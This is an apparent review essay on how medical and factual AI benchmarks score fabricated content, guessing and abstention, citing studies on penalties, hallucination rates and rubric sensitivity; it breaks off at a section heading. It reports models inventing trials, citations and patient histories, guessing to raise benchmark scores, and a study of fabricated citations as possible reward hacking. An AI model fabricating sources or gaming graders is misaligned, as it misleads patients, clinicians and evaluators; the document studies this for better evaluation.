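A report that says C-reactive protein may be raised and should be checked loses nothing, because it offers a hypothesis and not a result.

Under this rule, the points lost for a fabrication depend on how much of the report it affects, which is not possible with a flat deduction. The grader also has more to do, because it has to find the fabrication and then trace which conclusions rest on it. Bokov and colleagues' model grader scores each criterion in a separate call, so the call that scores reasoning has to detect the invented finding independently, and it may not always do so. Free-form reports by Qwen3-Next-80B, the lowest-ranked model, averaged 1.62 for factual accuracy but 2.53 for coherence of reasoning. The grader may have missed some factual errors when it scored reasoning, but the gap does not prove this, because some of the errors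 may have played no part in the reasoning.

The rule probably would not cover Answer D. Bokov and colleagues define a fabricated fact as something absent from the patient's case, such as a symptom, test result or treatment, and an invented trial is none of these. A strict physician might still give the answer 2 points instead of 3 for factual accuracy, since full marks require clear sources.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) is stricter about fabrications that do no immediate harm. On its five-point scale for factual accuracy, an answer with "plausible but unsupported fabrications" gets 2, the same as one with significant factual errors. An answer with minor inaccuracies that would not mislead anyone gets 3. A fabrication can therefore lower the score more than a minor inaccuracy with equally small consequences, without any penalty outside the rubric.

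### Recording critical failures outside the score

A designer can also report serious errors alongside the score instead of counting them in it. Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026) do this in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, for a Korean chatbot that explains people's screening results. They score each answer from 0 to 2 on each of seven modules and take a weighted average. They separately mark an answer as a critical failure if it contains any listed error, such as a numerical hallucination, an unsupported medical claim or false reassurance.

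Their reason is "to prevent disqualifying errors from being averaged away". Medical safety carries 0.167 of the total weight, so an answer that gets 0 for safety and full marks for everything else still scores 1.67 out of 2. The simpler of the two systems they tested averaged 1.695, so an answer containing a clearly harmful statement could look almost typical.

The systems differed in whether one specialised agent or several answered each question. On 120 questions, using several agents raised the average score from 1.695 to 1.797, according to the main model grader. The share of answers with a critical failure fell only slightly, from 15.0% to 13.3%. The average alone would have shown a clear improvement, but not that about one answer in seven still contained a disqualifying error.

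The types of failure also changed in ways the total doesn't show. Numerical hallucinations fell from 6 to 2, but answers that misclassified a result as normal or abnormal rose from 3 to 7, and errors about the direction of a trend rose from 0 to 4. The second system may have invented fewer numbers and misread more real ones, though the counts are too small to be sure.

Kim, Lee and Cheon's safety module covers only what an answer states, and omissions count under other modules. *GAPS*, however, counts a failure to refute dangerous advice as a safety error, so the two benchmarks can give the same answer different safety scores. Kim, Lee and Cheon's rubric would also separate A from D if the screening record or a retrieved document supported the 4-gram limit. One module requires every claim to be traceable to such a source, and D's trial could not be traced to one. This requirement is possible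 because the chatbot works from supplied material.

### Borderline cases

The division between content and harm is least clear when an invented source supports bad advice. Suppose answer C recommends 8 grams and cites the invented trial of 3,412 patients as proof that this is safe. Its score is still 4, because the dose has already triggered the penalty. But the citation could make the answer more dangerous, since more people might follow it:

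$$\text{expected harm} = \text{probability that the user acts on the advice} \times \text{harm if they do}$$

*GAPS* grades risk by assuming that the user acts on the answer, so it covers the harm from acting but not the likelihood that the user will act. An invented source mainly affects that likelihood. Bokov and colleagues argue for judging persuasiveness separately from clinical correctness. They cite a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The experiment supports the worry about plausible but wrong advice, but it does not measure how much an invented citation adds.

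A benchmark that subtracts points could deduct more when a fabrication supports dangerous advice, but this is impossible if any dangerous advice already scores zero. Under zeroing, the difficult cases are those just below the threshold for dangerous advice. Suppose an answer advises someone with a persistent cough to wait another month before seeing a doctor, which a grader would normally call inferior but not dangerous. If the answer also cites an invented trial showing that such coughs nearly always clear up, the patient is more likely to wait. If the grader decides that the citation makes the advice dangerous, the answer scores 0 instead of receiving a modest deduction. The definitions of S3 and S4 are about the recommendation itself, so they give little guidance on that decision.

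Whether a fabrication is harmless can also depend on who reads it. D's invented trial does not harm the healthy adult who asked. If the answer added that the trial had shown 4 grams a day to be equally safe for people with liver disease, the recommended maximum would still be correct for the person asking and earn its 6 points, but a reader with liver disease might take far too much. A grader who considers only the person asking would give the answer 20, and one who considers other likely readers would give it 10.

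## The case for a separate hallucination penalty

A correct answer about paracetamol can cite an invented trial and still get the same score as one that invents nothing. People who favour a separate penalty consider this a failure of the benchmark, because users need to know whether they can trust a model's statements without checking them. They argue that users can't do that checking themselves, and that neither a list of criteria nor a single total score is a substitute for it.

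### What readers notice

An invented trial can have a sample size, a journal and a plausible result, just like a real one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that users often miss such inventions because they lack the expertise or don't check the answer closely enough. A reader who can't tell real details from invented ones can't confidently use any of them, so even a harmless invention makes the true details around it less useful.

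Experiments support this only in part. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people correct answers to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with false answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written on request. Most participants also saw refusals. A typical participant rated the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones, so readers noticed some difference. But people already know a little about everyday questions, and one invented detail in an otherwise correct answer about cancer treatment is probably much harder to spot.

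The same participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Nahar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI-generated persona invented answers to unanswerable questions 52% of the time, and users accepted the invention in more than half of those cases. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a penalty, and training a model on them could reward invention. A model's explanations may not help users spot errors either. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents were less likely to detect errors when they were given explanations written by a language model.

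The claim that fabrication damages trust has weaker support. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, studied 192 users and found that hallucinations didn't make them distrust chatbots in general. The users adjusted their trust to the stakes and to what they knew about the subject. People can only do this if they catch some of the errors. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students most often mentioned faulty citations and invented information, but those without expertise in the subject missed subtler faults. The greater danger may be that users trust chatbots too much because they don't notice fabrications.

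### Errors nobody listed

A rubric writer can specify the correct limit for paracetamol but can't list every trial an answer might invent. Farrow and colleagues found that criteria checking a specific fact were 2.14 times as likely as other criteria to separate correct answers from hallucinated ones, which suggests that a rubric works best when its writer had the relevant fact in mind.

The Saudi dialect benchmark in *Beyond Fluency* avoids the problem because its negative criteria are added after the models have answered. Native speakers first turn a reference answer into positive criteria for all models, before seeing any model's output. They then read each answer and add negative criteria specific to it, one for every error the model introduced, with a justification that points to the passage. These experts need to recognise an error such as a false etymology when they read it, but they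 don't have to predict it in advance.

This takes a lot of expert time. Experts had to read 124 answers to test four models on the benchmark's 31 questions, and each new model adds another 31 answers. It would be hard to do the same for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The experts also set each penalty after seeing the answer, which allows more inconsistency than using a list of penalties fixed in advance.

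### Ignorance and invention in one score

Two models can get similar scores for different reasons. In *Beyond Fluency*, GPT-5.6 averaged 52.6% and Gemini 3.7 averaged 50.7%. The experts recorded similar numbers of omissions for both (24 and 22), but 6 hallucinations for GPT-5.6 and 18 for Gemini 3.7. Someone choosing between them for a customer service system would want to know about this difference, which the averages don't show.

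However, those averages already include penalties for hallucination. Deducting points changes the total without showing why, so this argument supports a separate published count more than a separate deduction. A designer can use both, as in *AgenticFinBench*, where accounting for hallucinations moved one system from first place to fourth and another from fifth to first.

Even a formula designed to expose weaknesses can hide them. *HalluScan* (2026) multiplies three components together so that a high value on one can't mask a low value on another:

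$$\text{score} = (1-e)^{0.4} \times c^{0.3} \times (1-f)^{0.3}$$

Here $e$ is the share of claims that contradict verified facts, $c$ measures how coherent the answer is, and $f$ is the share of claims that no source supports. Suppose an answer is perfectly coherent and contradicts no verified fact, but half its claims have no source. Its score is $0.5^{0.3}$, or 0.81, which most readers would take for a good result.

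### Why a harmless fabrication might count

A benchmark score is useful because it predicts how a model will behave in other conversations. A model that invents a trial to support the right dose of paracetamol may invent another to support a wrong one. Supporters of a separate penalty therefore treat a fabrication as evidence about the model even when the answer is correct and nobody is hurt, while opponents say such a fabrication can be ignored. The supporters' argument assumes that models which invent more harmless details also invent more harmful ones. That is plausible, and a benchmark that recorded both kinds could test it.

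Fabrications can also reach people other than the user. In one case in *ResidencyRL*, a patient had symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The untrained version of the model cut the consultation short and reasonably advised emergency care, but then filled the clinical note with a medical history the patient had never given. A penalty for unsafe advice might not apply, yet another doctor could treat the patient on the basis of that note. Norman and colleagues make a similar point about law. A court disciplined lawyers in 2025 for filing documents that cited invented cases, and the error would have carried forward into later work if nobody had noticed it.

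These examples are persuasive for text that enters a record. They say less about an aside that one person reads once and forgets.

### What benchmarks charge

Designers who penalise fabrication have to decide how serious it is compared with other faults. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) tests agents on 220 work tasks and scores each result from 0 to 1 for completion. It then subtracts a fixed amount for each of ten types of risk found in the work, to a minimum of 0. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) built SkillBench to test whether models can combine several skills in one task. SkillBench uses a cap instead of deductions.

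| Benchmark | Charge for fabrication | Charge for a safety breach | Who detects fabrication | Evidence on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQBench | 0.8 out of 1 | 1.0 | Automated checks and one model grader, with evidence required from the files or log | No validation yet |
| *ResidencyRL* | 2 out of 3 | 3 for a contraindicated action, 1 for violations in a catch-all category; in adversarial cases, also 3 for a missed warning sign or underestimated urgency and 2 for a missed critical question | A model grader that sees the true patient scenario | Grading as a whole correlates with clinicians' judgement but favours the trained model |
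| *Beyond Fluency* | Set by experts for each error, with no lower limit on the score | None | Native Saudi experts with a reference answer | Agreement between experts not yet measured |
| SkillBench | Score capped at 3 out of 10 | None | GPT-4.1, which also wrote the tasks | No test reported |

An otherwise perfect answer with one fabrication keeps 20% of the maximum score in SQBench, 33% in *ResidencyRL* and 30% in SkillBench. These similar figures may reflect a shared intuition that fabrication removes most of an answer's value, but they aren't evidence that the intuition is right.

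The benchmarks agree less about how heavily to penalise fabrication relative to safety violations. SQBench penalises it 80% as much as a safety breach. *ResidencyRL* penalises it two-thirds as much as a contraindicated action, but twice as much as the violations in its catch-all safety category. *EvidenceAgentBench* deducts 6 points for fabricated citations and 3 for recommending a treatment to a specific patient. Some of the difference comes from the tasks, since a research summary with invented sources has failed at its main purpose.

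The size of SQBench's 0.8 penalty for fabrication does not affect its main ranking. That ranking counts only "strict passes", which require full completion and no penalties, so a fabricated source disqualifies a result just as a formatting violation with a 0.4 penalty does. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a market research report that met every functional requirement. Automated checks confirmed that the report contained links, but a further check found that several were unverifiable or apparently invented. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.20, and the report failed.

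Such cases were rare. Sun ran 27 model configurations and recorded factual or source hallucinations in 190 of 5,940 results. Of the 2,348 results that were otherwise complete, only five failed because of a hallucination, while 92 failed for wasting resources. The other 185 results with hallucinations would have failed anyway. This is some evidence that fabrication usually comes with faults a rubric already penalises, although the figures include only the fabrications that the checks detected.

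*ResidencyRL* includes a hallucination penalty in the reward it uses to both train and evaluate the model. Clinicians later compared the trained and untrained versions on 97 cases and preferred the trained one overall in 87.6% of them. Freedom from hallucinations was the only one of eight dimensions without a significant difference, and 77.3% of its ratings were ties. *ResidencyRL* attributes the ties to low hallucination rates in both versions. If that is correct, the penalty had little to correct.

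SkillBench deducts 1 point for each missing skill and caps an answer containing a fabrication at 3 points, so a perfect answer can lose as much for a fabrication as for seven missing skills. An answer that already has 3 points or fewer loses nothing. The benchmark checks whether an answer is faithful to the task rather than whether it is true of the world. It instructs GPT-4.1 to make up realistic data for each task, and the grader applies the cap if an answer alters or adds to that data.

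Allowing scores below zero can also decide a ranking. In *Beyond Fluency*, GPT-5.6 scored −44.8% on one question, and Kimi K3 came first overall with 53.1%. If the benchmark had counted negative scores as zero, GPT-5.6 would have averaged about 55.2%, ahead of Kimi K3's average of about 54.0%. The penalties cover every type of error, but the negative scores typically came from hallucinations or cultural misattributions on a central point.

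### A separate test for fabrication

Another option is to leave advice benchmarks unchanged and measure fabrication in a test designed for it. Norman and colleagues propose three requirements for such tests. Developers should be able to repeat the tests privately while building a model, so that they don't tune it by submitting repeatedly to a public leaderboard. The questions, code and scores should be open to other researchers. And experts in each field should help from the start, because people outside a field don't know which mistakes matter in it.

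They accept that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour, but consider this small beside the cost of training a model. Many teams can also use the same expert questions for several generations of models. They say less about a drawback of openness, which is that developers can train on published questions. Sun keeps SQBench's tasks hidden for this reason, but this makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

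Dedicated tests can make detection much more reliable. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on detecting hallucinations, two annotators judged the answers of 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence, and their Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. The two oncology fellows who applied rubric criteria to the pancreatic cancer answers reached only 0.518. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that people can agree closely about fabrication when they have a verified answer to check against.

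The competition uses the questions in *HalluScore*, whose annotators also record invented details in answers that are correct on the main point. They would mark the paracetamol trial as invented, although the answer as a whole would still count as "no hallucination". A dedicated test can therefore find fabrications that a rubric doesn't cover, but only on its own questions. A model that rarely invents facts in short answers might do so more often in a long treatment plan, so a good result on the dedicated test doesn't show that the model's answers in a separate medical benchmark are free of fabrication.

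### Arbitrary charges and unreliable graders

Sun acknowledges that nobody has calibrated SQBench's penalties against how often each failure occurs or how much it matters. A flat penalty can give odd results. If a paracetamol benchmark deducted 80% of the maximum score for any fabrication, the correct answer with an invented trial would keep 4 of its 20 points, while the answer that gave the daily maximum as 2 grams, half the correct figure, would keep 14. To justify those scores, a designer would have to believe that inventing a trial was much worse than getting the limit wrong, even though the question asked for the limit. Asking users to set the penalty would not solve this, since participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment preferred a false answer to none.

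The larger the penalty, the more a wrongly flagged hallucination lowers a score. SQBench requires independent evidence before it penalises a hallucination, but it doesn't keep copies of the web pages that agents use. If a genuine page moved before the check, it could look like an invented source and lower a perfect report's score by 0.8. A grader with no reference at all could also mistake a true claim for a fabrication because of gaps in its own knowledge.

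Norman and colleagues put 64 questions about voting and medical diagnosis to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and collected expert answers to the same questions. An automated system scored both sets for hallucination. On the medical questions, the physician's answers, which served as the correct ones, scored considerably worse than the model's, mainly because they contained more factual claims. The physician also cited no sources and, when pressed for one, replied "med school". A penalty based on these scores would have ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above the physician. The definition of hallucination may be part of the problem, since it includes unverified claims stated without qualification, even true ones that lack a source. Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must help design the measure.

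## The case for scoring confident errors below admitted ignorance

Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only help under that rule, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits what it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper largely from OpenAI, that this is why models still fabricate after years of work to stop them. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring and doubt that more hallucination tests, such as those Norman and colleagues propose, would be enough.

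### Why guessing pays

A model picks up some errors in pretraining, when it learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them, and many appear in the text once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model is fitted well to its training text, its error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear there exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. As an illustration, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

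OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable because later stages of training could teach a model to abstain. But developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers with a rubric on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, an admission of ignorance may score lower than a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations. Adding one more hallucination test would hardly change the incentive to guess, because a model that learned to abstain would gain on that test and lose on most of the others.

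Benchmark scores can't be the only pressure on developers, because customers also complain about invented facts. The argument is still right about a flaw that benchmark designers can fix.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - k(1-p)$$

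points. Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when

$$p \ge \frac{k}{k+1}$$

| Penalty $k$ | Confidence needed before answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | Any |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday. Under ordinary scoring, guessing a date scores slightly better on average than admitting ignorance. With a penalty of $k = 4$ points for a wrong answer, guessing loses 3.99 points on average.

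Kalai and colleagues also propose ending each question with an instruction to answer only above a given confidence level, followed by the points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". This is in effect an open rubric, which some university entrance exams in India already use. If the penalty is secret, the ranking depends on a threshold the models weren't given, and a model that answers more often may win at $k = 1$ but lose at $k = 9$ to one that abstains more often. When the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust how often it abstains and come first at every threshold. Testers can also raise the threshold and check whether the model makes fewer errors.

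Models seem to respond to such instructions. The two small models that Kim, Gal and colleagues tested did so when invited to admit uncertainty. But people who ask a chatbot about a medicine don't state a penalty for errors, so a model could do well under an open rubric and go back to guessing in ordinary use.

### Penalising guesses in retrieval products

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied $k = 4$ to three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents, and to a model without documents. They asked each system the same 1,000 short factual questions three times. The products could search a collection with one web document per question, but for 18 questions the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions as "canaries" and scored any product's answer to them as wrong, even if it was true, because the product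 must have used something other than the documents.

| System | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered | Canaries answered | Score at $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| Model without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Not applicable | −1.933 |

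The products were about equally accurate when they answered, and differed mainly in how often they declined. Gemini's product had the highest plain accuracy but came second to OpenAI's under the penalty, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Do Rosario and colleagues did not tell the products the scoring rule. OpenAI's and Gemini's products were instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but CustomGPT.ai's was not.

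The ranking also depends on the canary rule. CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and colleagues, and its product overtakes Gemini's when $k$ rises to 9, by 0.645 to 0.588. But 33 of the 53 answers that Gemini's product gave to canaries were true. If true answers to canaries had counted as correct, Gemini's product would have stayed ahead of CustomGPT.ai's at $k = 9$, by about 0.698 to 0.665, and would have beaten OpenAI's at $k = 1$. A company that wants answers only from its own files may choose to penalise true but ungrounded claims, though there is less reason to do so in a benchmark of medical advice.

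### Reporting guesses as a separate figure

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a figure for guessing alongside its scores. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe. The main index runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, which is the rule above with $k = 1$. The separate figure is

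$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered wrongly}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

where the denominator includes the questions that the model declined. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort. The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

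A hallucination rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not that 59% of its answers are false. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, gets 60 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 60%, but only 6% of its responses are false. Another model gets 300 right, gets 70 wrong and declines 630. Its rate is only 10%, although it gives more false answers than the first. In mid-2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

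The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. If the first model learned the 40 answers it used to decline, it would have 940 right and 60 wrong, and its hallucination rate would go from 60% to 100%. The main index would rise from 84 to 88, as it should. This matters more when the rate counts towards a total score. In version 5.0 of the firm's overall Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience accuracy carries 10% of the weight and the non-hallucination rate 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. If the index adds the two with those weights, learning the 40 answers would lower the model's total by 1.6 points.

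### Answers with many claims

The rule is simple for a question with one short answer, but a treatment plan contains many claims. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that it would be natural to consider how many. The strict version would discourage long answers. Suppose each claim independently has a 98% chance of being true. With $k = 4$, answering is worthwhile only if the whole answer has at least an 80% chance of being free of errors, which allows at most 11 claims. An answer with 30 claims, the average in one group that Farrow and colleagues checked, would be entirely true just 55% of the time, so the model would score better on average by saying nothing.

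A designer can apply the rule to each claim instead. If a claim earns $g$ points when true and loses $d$ points when false, stating it has an expected score at least as high as omitting it when $p \ge d/(g+d)$, where $p$ is the probability that the claim is true.

| Claim | Points if true ($g$) | Points lost if false ($d$) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer with $k = 4$ | 1 | 4 | 80% |
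| Dose of clotting factor, with the largest HealthBench penalty | 8 | 10 | 56% |
| Required decision in the cancer-care rubric | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Detail outside the criteria, no separate penalty | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Detail outside the criteria, separate penalty | 0 | More than 0 | 100% |

The criterion for the clotting-factor dose is worth 8 points in the haemophilia case. To require 80% confidence before a model gives a dose, a designer would have to deduct 32 points for a wrong one, more than three times the largest penalty HealthBench uses.

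Zhang and colleagues wrote the cancer-care rubric for patients with nasopharyngeal cancer. Most of its criteria give 1 point for a correct statement, 0.5 for a partly complete one, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. The score is the average over the criteria, multiplied by 100, with negative results raised to 0. An error scores only half a point below an omission, so a model gains on average by guessing when it is more than one-third confident of being correct.

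Separating errors from omissions reveals different weaknesses. Across the 30 models, answers about initial tests left out 33.4% of the required decisions and got 0.3% wrong. In tumour staging, models left out only 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. A rubric that gave 0 for both would treat a missing blood test like a wrong cancer stage. Omission is not quite the same as admitted ignorance, though. A model that omits the stage and one that says it can't determine it would probably both get 0 on that criterion, although other criteria cover whether the model judged the evidence sufficient.

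The −0.5 also applies only where somebody has written a criterion. If a model stages the tumour correctly and supports the right treatment with an invented trial, it meets the criteria for both decisions. Zhang and colleagues' faithfulness criteria concern claims about the patient, so they probably wouldn't cover the trial either. A separate penalty would cover it, but a detail outside the criteria could then lose points and never gain any, as the last row of the table shows. A model that maximises its score should therefore leave out every such detail it isn't certain of, including a useful warning that the rubric writer forgot.

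### Refusals and thin answers

Training experiments show that models do learn to say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small models with different rewards and compared their long answers. One reward gave 1 point if no sentence in the answer lacked support and 0 otherwise. Another paid only for covering the points in a rubric. A third gave half its weight to support, 40% to the rubric and 10% to whether a grader preferred the answer to one from the untrained model. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

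| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage (0 to 1) | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, rubric and preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The other model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, changed more under the support-only reward. Its coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163, and its answers shrank from 19.4 factual sentences to 8.6. In early runs the answers shortened so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for those too brief to judge.

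The support-only reward is cruder than the rule Kalai and colleagues propose, because it gives full marks to a nearly empty answer, while their rule gives "I don't know" 0 points and a correct answer 1 point. The experiment therefore shows the risk of penalising false claims without also rewarding content. A benchmark that combines a rubric with a deduction for fabrication is closer to the third reward, which improved both support and coverage in both models. Even so, when the trained versions of Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, more than 99% of their answers contained at least one unsupported sentence, whichever reward was used.

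Refusals can be mistakes too. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 289 times outside the canaries, and in 11% of those cases its search had returned sources. If abstaining scores 0, a system that found the answer but refused to give it scores the same as one that found nothing. That seems fair when a wrong answer is dangerous, but either refusal may fail someone who needs urgent advice.

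### Whether rewards explain fake citations

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring, but the rewards in later training could also encourage fabrication. An invented citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check it, so a model could earn a high reward for citing sources that do not exist. This would be reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this explanation with hypotheses registered in advance. The study used 900 questions about law, science and medicine, which called for well-known sources, obscure but real ones, or sources that do not exist. It put them to 12 versions of open models, some of them base models with only pretraining and the rest with one or more later stages of training.

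Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models. In the base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length alone can't explain the rise. The base models' figures are low partly because these models rarely cite anything, and a fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations.

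Naboulsi's main prediction was that, if rewards drive fabrication, later training would increase it most on questions about obscure but real sources, where the incentive to invent one is strongest. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage, but the prediction failed because fabrication rose about as much on questions about well-known sources. Most of the increase also appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because models may simply be following the instruction to cite. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

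Naboulsi trained a simple grader on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, without checking the sources. It preferred the fully trained model's answer to the base model's in 85.8% of pairs, and in 78.8% of pairs where the two answers differed by at most one citation. Asking models for sources made them cite more often, while telling them that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced the share of answers that cited anything to 31.9%, from 67.7% with a neutral prompt. A rubric that awards points for citing evidence without checking that the evidence exists encourages models to cite more, as asking for sources does.

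## Whether rubrics notice fabricated content

People who argue against a separate hallucination penalty assume that a fabrication that matters will lower the rubric score anyway. Farrow and colleagues tested this on pairs of medical answers, one of which contained a known error. In all three benchmarks they tried, the two answers most often got the same score, and invented evidence was among the errors that affected scores least.

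### Comparing answers in pairs

Farrow and colleagues report their results as paired AUROC. This is the share of pairs in which the answer without the error scores higher, with each tie counted as half a pair:

$$\text{paired AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs where the better answer scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the better answer scores higher in three of ten pairs, ties in six and scores lower in one, the paired AUROC is (3 + 3)/10, or 0.6, counting each tie as half. A rubric that always favoured the better answer would get 1. A result of 0.5 could mean that every pair tied or that errors raised scores as often as they lowered them, so the share of ties matters too.

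### Criteria that name a fact

The first experiment used MedHallu, a set of medical questions, each with a correct answer and a similar but false one written by a language model. The questions and correct answers come from abstracts of research papers. A false answer counts as easy, medium or hard according to how many of three strong models failed to detect it. Farrow and colleagues left out 510 of the 1,000 pairs because a grader could have told the answers apart without checking the facts. In those pairs, the correct answer referred to the original study, with phrases like "our findings", and the false one seldom did.

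They graded the other 490 pairs with three kinds of rubric. One was a fixed list of 12 general criteria, such as "The response must be medically accurate and not contain factual errors". The other two were generated automatically for each question. OpenRubrics generated about eight criteria, all general principles, and RubricHub generated about 29, most of which named a particular fact. The table gives the paired AUROC for the weakest and strongest of three graders. The third, Llama3-70B, fell between them in all but one case.

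| Rubric | Qwen3-14B, all pairs | Qwen3-14B, hard pairs | GPT-4.1, all pairs | GPT-4.1, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General list | 0.583 | 0.397 | 0.794 | 0.641 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 | 0.513 | 0.669 | 0.580 |
| RubricHub | 0.785 | 0.736 | 0.826 | 0.792 |

With the general list, the weaker grader scored the false answer higher in 46.7% of hard pairs and the correct answer higher in only 26.2%. RubricHub's criteria closed most of the gap between the graders, presumably because a grader that can read the relevant fact in the rubric doesn't need to know it already.

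Tailoring criteria to the question wasn't enough by itself, though. GPT-4.1 did considerably worse with OpenRubrics than with the general list, which at least included an instruction to look for factual errors. The general list distinguished the answers mostly through its criteria on accuracy and medical guidelines. Criteria on relevance and completeness contributed little.

Farrow and colleagues then removed the criteria in RubricHub's rubrics that a grader could settle by looking something up. These made up 79% of the criteria for hard pairs. Without them, GPT-4.1's paired AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39.0%.

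This is good evidence that specific criteria help, but the conditions were unusually favourable. RubricHub had access to most of the abstract that the correct answer came from. A small model that only checked whether this text supported each answer did nearly as well as RubricHub.

### One planted error per answer

In the second experiment, Farrow and colleagues planted errors in answers that OpenAI's o3 had written for three existing benchmarks: HealthBench (a sample of 500 questions), HealthBench Professional (physician-written tasks covering clinicians' own use of chatbots) and LiveMedBench (which draws on medical cases posted online).

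The 13 types of error included fabricated evidence, wrong doses, wrong thresholds (such as the blood pressure to aim for), wrong treatments, missed contraindications, unsupported extra diagnoses, omissions and overconfidence. Two models first had to agree that a given type of error could be introduced into an answer. Another model then made a small edit to introduce it, without access to the rubric. For fabricated evidence, it could add about two sentences but had to leave the original text almost unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and a further model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. The usual grader for each benchmark then scored the original and the altered answer separately.

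Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They made this judgement in every review of a wrong dose, a wrong threshold or under-triage, which means telling a patient who needs prompt care to wait. In one pair, the edit changed the suggested pain relief for a child's ear infection from paracetamol or ibuprofen to aspirin, and both reviewers mentioned that aspirin can harm children.

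The clinicians were much less sure about fabricated evidence. Only half of those reviews found that it could change care, and the two reviewers agreed on two of the nine pairs. One answer about hair transplants gave a correct survival rate for the grafts, and the edit added an invented registry analysis of over 15,000 cases. A physiotherapist thought this was unethical but wouldn't change the patient's management. A doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent to the operation. The case closely resembles the paracetamol answer that gives the right limit and cites an invented trial, and it suggests that clinicians disagree about whether such an invention matters.

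### Which errors lowered the score

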